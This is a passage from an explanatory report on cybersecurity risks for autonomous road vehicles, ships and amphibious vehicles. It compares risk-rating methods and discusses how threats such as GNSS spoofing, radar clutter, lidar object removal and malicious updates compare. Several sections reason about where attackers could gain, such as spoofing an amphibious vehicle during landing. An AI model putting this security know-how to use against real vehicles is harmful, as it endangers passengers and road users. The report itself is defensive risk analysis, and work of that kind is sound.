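The Quadski measures its speed with its wheels on land and a small impeller in the water. Kogut and colleagues warn that both may be unreliable while the vehicle moves between the two. If the wheels spin at 3 metres per second while the vehicle floats forward at 1 metre per second, a position calculated from the wheels will be 20 metres wrong after 10 seconds.

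Satellite positioning normally corrects such an error, but a wave washing over the antenna blocks the signal. The vehicle then depends on its inertial sensors until the antenna is clear and the receiver has found the satellites again.

### The change of motion model

The software also needs a model of how the vehicle responds to commands. On land, a wheeled vehicle's steering angle largely determines the arc of its turn. A floating vehicle keeps its momentum, and currents and waves push it sideways.

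There is no single moment at which one model replaces the other. *DUKW-21 Autonomous Navigation*, a report on an amphibious cargo vehicle, defines a transition zone in which the wheels or tracks touch the seabed while the vehicle is still partly under water. In this zone, the water carries some of the weight:

maximum grip = friction coefficient × (weight − buoyancy)

If buoyancy supports 80% of the vehicle's weight, the tyres have a fifth of the grip they would have on dry land with the same friction coefficient. The vehicle may then slide instead of turning as the software predicts.

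In *Geometry-Aware Surrogate for Real-Time Hydrodynamics Estimation of Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, Waheed, Gallantree and Hasnain (2026) trained a neural network to predict the forces of water on a vehicle fast enough for use while driving. They then drove a full-size vehicle through water of different depths and fed its recorded motion to the network. The network predicted drag that rose with the square of the speed and buoyancy that rose in proportion to the depth, as physics requires. This is good evidence that the network learned the right relationships, but the trials did not test whether a vehicle steers better with it.

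### Where an attacker could gain

The weaknesses below are inferences, and how much they matter on a real beach is unknown.

Rough water may force designers to loosen their alarm thresholds. *Design, Locomotion, and Control of Amphibious Robots* (2026) recommends filters that adapt to conditions, because waves and currents distort readings in the water and wheel slip distorts them on land. But, as with satellite positioning, a filter that expects larger errors also accepts larger false values. If surf raises the combined variance (P + R) in the outlier test from 1 to 4, the largest error that passes doubles from about 2 metres to 4.

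Radar clutter could help an attacker in a similar way. Suppose a radar reports an object only if its echo is at least four times the average level around it, and a buoy returns an echo of 15 units. In calm water with an average of 1, an attacker has to add more than 2.75 units of noise to hide the buoy. If waves have already raised the average to 3, anything above 0.75 is enough.

The surf also makes some attacks harder. A lidar on a rolling, pitching vehicle is difficult to hit with a laser, and software that filters out brief wave crests would do the same to a false object that appears only intermittently.

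An attacker may gain more from the lack of other evidence during the landing, when wheel sensors are unreliable, scan matching is weak and satellite fixes come and go, leaving few measurements to check a false one against. A GNSS spoofer could also exploit the moment when the antenna comes out of the water, because the receiver is then searching for signals and may accept stronger false ones. The attacker then doesn't have to take over gradually from the real signals. An attack that erases an object's points from the lidar data would leave a gap, which might look suspicious on a road but is normal over water.

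The weakness most specific to amphibious vehicles is a false signal of contact with the ground. *Polymander II* (2026) describes a salamander-like robot that switches from walking to swimming when force sensors in its feet detect that it is afloat. These sensors measure magnetic fields, so a strong magnet might falsify their readings, though probably only from very close.

The Quadski's position estimate would be easier to attack from a distance. On a beach that drops 1 metre for every 50 metres from the shore, a spoofer that moves the calculated position 40 metres towards land makes the depth taken from the chart 0.8 metres too shallow. The sonar would still measure the true depth, so the depth filter might resist the error. But the Mode Controller also uses the position directly and could start the landing sequence too early.

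The vehicle might then lower its wheels and turn off its water jet while still afloat. Kogut and colleagues note that a vehicle on the water generally needs a minimum speed to turn, and that it should meet the waves head-on. Without thrust, it could swing sideways to the waves, which might capsize it. Its software might also start to rely on wheels that are spinning freely.

A designer could require several independent signs that the vehicle has touched ground before it switches from water jet to wheels, such as load on the wheels, a shallow sonar reading and no more rocking from waves. Kogut and colleagues also consider running the water jet and the wheels together during the passage. Switching too early would then do less harm, because the water jet would still provide thrust.

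### Few, slow and often supervised

There are good reasons to give these weaknesses a low priority. Amphibious vehicles are rare, so an attacker has few targets, and most spend only a small part of each journey at the water's edge. Many are also slow. At its planned 3.6 knots, the Japanese bus would take about 11 seconds to cover 20 metres on the water, giving a person on board time to notice an error and take over.

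People often control amphibious vehicles as they move between water and land. Visitors to a demonstration of the Sea Ox drove it in and out of the water with a handheld controller, although it also surveyed the beach on its own using GPS. In the Kinburn landing, the boat was guided remotely.

These points make a successful attack less likely, but not all of them apply to every vehicle. The Quadski is fast, and a remote operator can help only while the radio link works. A tourist bus that uses the same ramp every day gives an attacker a known place to prepare. An operator who notices a problem on a road can usually stop the vehicle, but a vehicle that stops in surf loses the speed it needs to keep facing the waves.

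## Which attack surfaces are judged most serious

Amphibious vehicles can be a low priority even if they are easy to attack, because they are few, slow and often supervised. Rankings for cars and ships also depend on more than whether an attack works.

### Impact and feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, separates how much harm an attack would do from how easily someone could carry it out. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) explains that analysts rate the impact on road users from negligible to severe in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy). They rate feasibility from very low to high, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5, for example with a lookup table.

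Scale and ease of detection also matter. The highest safety rating, severe, covers life-threatening or fatal injuries, so an attack that kills one person gets the same rating as one that kills a thousand. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) instead counts the number of vehicles affected as part of the impact. It rates stealthiness separately, which matters because a car that detects an attack can slow down. An attack scores low on stealthiness if the broadcast messages reveal the problem, and high if no known check catches it.

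### How one attack can get different scores

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility but does not prescribe one. The simplest is based only on how the attacker reaches the target. A network attack rates high, an attack from an adjacent network rates medium, a local attack rates low, and a physical attack rates very low.

The second method uses a formula from CVSS, a common system for scoring software flaws:

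exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on how the attacker reaches the target, C on the attack's complexity, P on the access rights it needs, and U on whether a user must act. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the product of the other three is at most 0.556, so the result cannot exceed 0.91. Anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou therefore object that both methods rate every physical attack as very low, however poorly the maker protected the part.

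A roadside laser fits neither method well. The attacker is near the car but neither touches it nor uses a network, so one analyst might choose "adjacent" and another "physical". Switching from "adjacent" to "physical" would alone lower the rating from medium to very low.

The third method adds points for the attacker's time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. The table applies the standard's example points to a roadside lidar attack, using levels invented for illustration.

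| Factor | First attacker | Later attacker with a published method |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months (17) | Up to a week (1) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) |
| Knowledge of the target | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Opportunity | Moderate (4) | Moderate (4) |
| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Specialised (4) |
| Total | 31, very low | 12, high |

The lidar is the same in both columns. If the analyst decides that hitting a passing car is a "difficult" opportunity (10 points), the second total rises to 18, which is medium. Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in their own examples, where one method of disturbing a chip with electromagnetic pulses could receive any of the four ratings, depending on the attacker and on what others had already published.

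### Research attention is a different measure

According to figures cited in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), more than 86% of reported attacks on autonomous vehicles target perception, and about 60% of those target cameras. These shares reflect what researchers chose to study, which depends partly on cost and on what the law allows.

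But a published attack method reduces the time and expertise later attackers need, as the lidar example shows. A heavily studied surface may therefore become easier to attack unless manufacturers fix the weakness.

### Rankings for road vehicles

In an early ranking from 2015, Petit and Shladover judged satellite spoofing and false V2X messages to be the most dangerous attacks on automated vehicles. Few cars carried V2X radios at the time, so the ranking partly concerned vehicles that designers expected to build.

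The broadest recent assessment is the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The group brings together EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. National experts listed 107 risks and scored the impact and likelihood of each. The group singled out 14 risks with "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. It did not rank these 14.

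| Area | Risks listed | Among the top 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing and decision-making | 9 | 3 |
| Vehicle control | 14 | 3 |
| Sensing | 12 | 2 |
| Cloud and backend systems | 19 | 2 |
| High-risk suppliers | 18 | 2 |
| Communication and connectivity | 25 | 1 |
| Charging infrastructure | 8 | 1 |

The group considers vehicle control and decision-making particularly critical because attacks on them could kill people. It also treats communication and cloud systems as critical, since attackers often get in through them. It says the experts generally gave sensing risks lower scores.

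Much of what earlier sections call a sensor attack ranks high under decision-making, because the experts count sensor fusion and perception software in that category. One of the top decision-making risks is an attacker who uses "adversarial techniques" to change how the automated driving system behaves. The group's evidence for that risk includes the 60 km/h lidar experiments by Sato and colleagues. Both sensing risks in the top 14 concern attackers who move between the sensors and other vehicle systems.

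The scores are expert judgements, and the same experts listed and scored the risks, so a threat they overlooked got no score. The assessment also had a policy purpose, as it accompanies the group's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), which recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers.

Chakraborty and Chen ranked the attacks differently because they asked a narrower question. They reviewed 56 papers on physical attacks against perception and scored eight types of attack by how likely someone is to use them in daily life. Printed images of objects such as pedestrians, patches stuck on real objects and camouflage coatings scored highest. Their example of an unlikely attack is a laser setup that costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street. A related policy brief from UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute,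 places laser, sound and electromagnetic attacks towards the lower-risk end.

This is useful evidence about cost and convenience, but the score does not measure how much harm an attack would do. The study also excludes satellite spoofing and server breaches, so it cannot show that printed images are more dangerous than either. Laser attacks could also become cheaper, as radar attacks did when Vennam and colleagues built their spoofer from off-the-shelf parts.

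*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) rates threats to both sensors and networks using DREAD, which averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Misleading camera input scores 3.8, physical tampering with a control unit 3.6, an attack on the link between the car and the cloud 3.4, and a device that impersonates a sensor 3.0.

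Impersonating a sensor scores 4 for damage, against 3 for the camera attack, but its overall score is lower, mainly because it scores only 1 for affected users. Such small differences deserve little weight. For a software attack on the car's modem, the five listed scores average 3.2, but the study reports 2.6.

Another severity analysis placed remote control, false camera images, objects hidden from lidar and radar, satellite spoofing and false identities in cloud systems in its most dangerous group. That group covers nearly every surface, so it barely helps designers choose what to fix first. Complete assessments of attacks on driving AI are also scarce. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that Grosse and colleagues rated the exposure and severity of such attacks but did not do a full threat and risk assessment.

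### Rankings for ships

In *Cyber-attacks against the autonomous ship*, Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos used STRIDE, a method that considers six kinds of threat to each system: false identity, altered data, denial of responsibility for an action, leaked information, loss of service and unauthorised administrator rights. They scored impact and likelihood themselves, using a design for a ship that did not yet exist.

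The researchers rated false identity and loss of service as high risks for the engine systems, the bridge systems and the shore control centre. An attacker with administrator rights could control the entire ship, but the researchers rated this threat as only a medium risk because they considered it rare.

The likelihood ratings are open to question. The study lists high exposure to the internet as a sign that an attack is very likely, but it rates the main attacks on the bridge and shore systems as only moderately likely, even though it calls those systems highly exposed. It also puts economic damage in the same impact class as loss of life.

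Later work that drew on this and related analyses identified AIS, the electronic chart display and the maritime distress system as the most vulnerable systems on board. All three exchange or display information that other parts of the ship depend on. *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping* (Singapore University of Technology and Design, 2026) warns that a disruption in one area could affect navigation, communication and other connected systems. A ranking that scores each system separately may miss such effects.

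The rankings for vessels give more weight to position and communication than the road rankings do. This is reasonable because a vessel has no lane markings to follow and its operators may be hundreds of kilometres away.

### What UN Regulation 155 emphasises

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks before they can sell a new type of vehicle in the EU and other places that apply it. Annex 5 lists threats the assessment must consider. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in the list, under seven main headings.

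Most of the entries in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, concern servers, messages, software updates, outside connections and stored data. Sensors appear in only a few:

- One entry covers false messages and names GNSS alongside V2X. The prescribed response is to verify that messages are authentic, which a receiver cannot do with the original civilian GPS signal.
- Another covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". The response is to secure systems that have remote access, which would do little against a laser.
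- A third covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, but it does so in an entry about people who tamper with a vehicle's monitoring records.

The NIS Cooperation Group reads the regulation more broadly. It says the list explicitly includes spoofed sensor inputs and obliges manufacturers to show that they can detect and prevent such attacks. A manufacturer that takes the regulation seriously would have to consider them. But the annex does not name lidar, radar or a misled neural network, so the manufacturer and the approval authority determine how deep the analysis goes.

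The annex gives no scores, so the number of entries is not a ranking, but it does show that the annex was written mainly with computer security in mind. The list may still change, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records a British proposal from April 2026 to amend it to cover risks involving operators.

### The case for satellite positioning

Some consider false positions the worst threat because so much depends on position data, including a car's steering within its lane and a ship's chart, autopilot and AIS broadcasts. Satellite signals also supply the exact time, which vehicles may need to align data from different sensors.

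The next premise is that civilian signals are easy to imitate and most receivers cannot authenticate them. The last is that spoofing could disrupt several vehicles at once, as WardsAuto's *Inside the Growing Threat of GPS Spoofing* points out.

The best objection to the last premise is that an attacker will find it hard to affect many cars at once without being detected. To pull a car out of its lane undetected, an attacker using FusionRipper has to follow that car and shift its reported position by a carefully chosen amount. A transmitter that reaches every receiver in the area cannot do this for each car at once. It is more likely to cause large jumps in position, which the software can reject.

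The objection doesn't remove the danger to a single car, because Shen and colleagues showed that fusion can fail at moments of high uncertainty. The objection is also weaker for boats than for cars with good maps and lane detection, because an error of several hundred metres may go unnoticed in open water and still put a ship on a reef.

### The case for remote access

Cars of the same make often run the same software and rely on the same servers, so one flaw can expose all of them. The attacker can work from another country and try as often as the server allows. Researchers have been able to unlock cars across whole regions, which supports both points.

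However, the conclusion that remote access is the worst threat to safety also assumes that it leads to control over how the cars move. That assumption is questionable, since most of the known server flaws gave access to locks, locations and customer data. Some break-ins reached further into the car's systems, but not across many cars at once. The NIS Cooperation Group cites a 2023 demonstration in which researchers used a Bluetooth connection to get past a car's security gateway and reach its CAN buses. Bluetooth works only at short range, so that route does not by itself expose a fleet.

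Software updates are harder to dismiss because they are meant to change how the car works. The group's experts worry that a foreign government could force a manufacturer or supplier to send a harmful update. The company would sign the update with its real key, so the car would accept it.

Two events show that manufacturers have such access. In 2022, a tractor maker remotely disabled machines stolen in the war in Ukraine. In 2025, a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop its buses. Neither event shows that anyone could make vehicles steer into traffic. The group does not consider it highly likely that someone would deliberately use such access against a fleet, but says the consequences would be devastating.

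### The case for sensor fusion

Manufacturers argue that a car with several sensors can cope with the failure of one. That argument does not hold if sensor fusion fails in a way they did not expect, and the car may then have no other check on what it detects. This can happen because one specially shaped object can mislead the camera and lidar together.

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier surveys rarely assessed whether the effects of an attack survive fusion and the later stages. Khan and colleagues call it a critical blind spot that researchers have examined fusion least, even though it is meant to strengthen perception.

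But missing tests leave the risk uncertain and don't show that a component is weak. In existing benchmarks, fusion was more robust than a single sensor when an attacker targeted one sensor. An attacker at the roadside can also reach fusion software only through the sensors, so any such attack on fusion is also an attack on at least one sensor.

The argument supports testing fusion first, because the results could change the assessment of many other attacks, but it does not show that fusion is the most dangerous surface.

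### The case for the camera

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, argue that attention should return to the camera. They say researchers have studied GPS spoofing, CAN attacks and attacks on radar and lidar extensively, and that industry practices for detecting and mitigating them are "relatively mature". Vehicles increasingly rely on neural networks to interpret images, and some have no lidar or radar. An error in perception passes to planning and control with little human oversight.

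The premise about mature defences is the weak one, because the computer vision review excluded work unrelated to vision and so did not compare defences across all surfaces. Evidence from the other surfaces suggests that their defences are not mature. Pulse fingerprinting has failed against a stationary lidar, most autonomous vehicles on the road cannot authenticate satellite signals, and the newest version of CAN keeps every known weakness of the older ones. Far fewer researchers have studied radar than cameras.

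The conclusion does not depend entirely on that premise. A car that has only cameras cannot use lidar to check them, however well lidar is defended. Chakraborty and Chen also say in their ranking that attacks on cameras are cheap and need little skill. These are good reasons to expect people to try such attacks, but weaker reasons to expect crashes, because the original stop-sign patterns that Wang and colleagues tested fooled detectors but did not stop the simulated car from braking in time.

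### One car or a whole fleet

A simple calculation shows why people disagree about roadside attacks and server breaches:

expected serious injuries a year = successful attacks a year × cars affected per attack × chance of serious injury per car

All the numbers in the table are invented. The two breaches differ only in what the attacker can do with the cars.

| | Roadside attack | Server breach, driving controls | Server breach, locks only |
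|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year | 10 | 0.02 (one in 50 years) | 0.02 (one in 50 years) |
| Cars affected per attack | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of serious injury per car | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Expected serious injuries a year | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |

The breach is five times as serious as the roadside attacks if it reaches the driving controls, but only a hundredth as serious if it reaches just the locks. It becomes less serious than the roadside attacks when the chance of injury per affected car falls below 1%, since the two are equal at that point (0.02 × 5,000 × 1% = 1).

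How often breaches happen matters less in this example. A breach of the driving controls would remain the greater danger unless it happened less than once in 250 years. A breach of the locks would have to happen more than twice a year to be a greater danger than the roadside attacks. A designer can therefore learn more by checking whether a server command can reach the brakes than by refining estimates of how often someone breaks into a server.

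The ranking can also change if roadside attacks become more common. If someone publishes an easy roadside method and successful attacks rise from 10 to 100 a year, the expected injuries rise to 10 and exceed those from the breach.

An average also leaves out how the harm is spread over time. The breach of the driving controls would cause no injuries in most years and then about 250 at once, which could overwhelm a city's hospitals. A regulator may reasonably give such an event more weight than its average alone would justify.

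### What has happened on the roads

No injury appears to have been publicly traced to a deliberate sensor attack on an autonomous road vehicle. In 2020, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* reported that no significant cyberattack had hit a publicly deployed programme. In 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group wrote that there were still no recorded attacks directly targeting a vehicle's onboard AI.

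People do interfere with robotaxis, but by much simpler means. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. Like a successful ghost attack, a cone makes the car stop and block the road, but it costs almost nothing and requires no knowledge of lidar.

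This record fits Chakraborty and Chen's assumption that cost and convenience decide which attacks people use, although none of the recorded attacks required even a printed image. It also suggests that people more often aim to stop a robotaxi than to make it crash. The rankings focus on technical attacks, so they may miss the interference that fleet operators are most likely to face.

Real incidents involving carmakers' cloud systems have mainly been thefts or accidental leaks of data, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. Attackers have also disabled charging stations. These incidents don't show that criminals can control moving cars, but the data thefts confirm that attackers do get into systems from which they could launch a more serious attack. Satellite interference has the longest record of disruption, but most of the evidence comes from crewed ships.

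The lack of known injuries from attacks on the road is only moderate evidence of low risk. There were few driverless cars until recently, and a larger fleet gives attackers more targets. Attackers can also change their methods quickly once one of them succeeds, so the past frequency of attacks is a poorer guide to future risk than the past frequency of mechanical faults.

Some attacks might also have gone unrecognised. Khan and colleagues cite 617 autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total does not show whether an attack contributed to any of them. The NIS Cooperation Group warns that an attack on the onboard AI would be hard to prove because the systems are so complex.

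The evidence available to crash investigators depends partly on what the car records. If it keeps the raw lidar data from before the crash, they could look for the scattered points that a high-frequency removal attack leaves, but a log of detected objects alone would omit whatever the attack hid.
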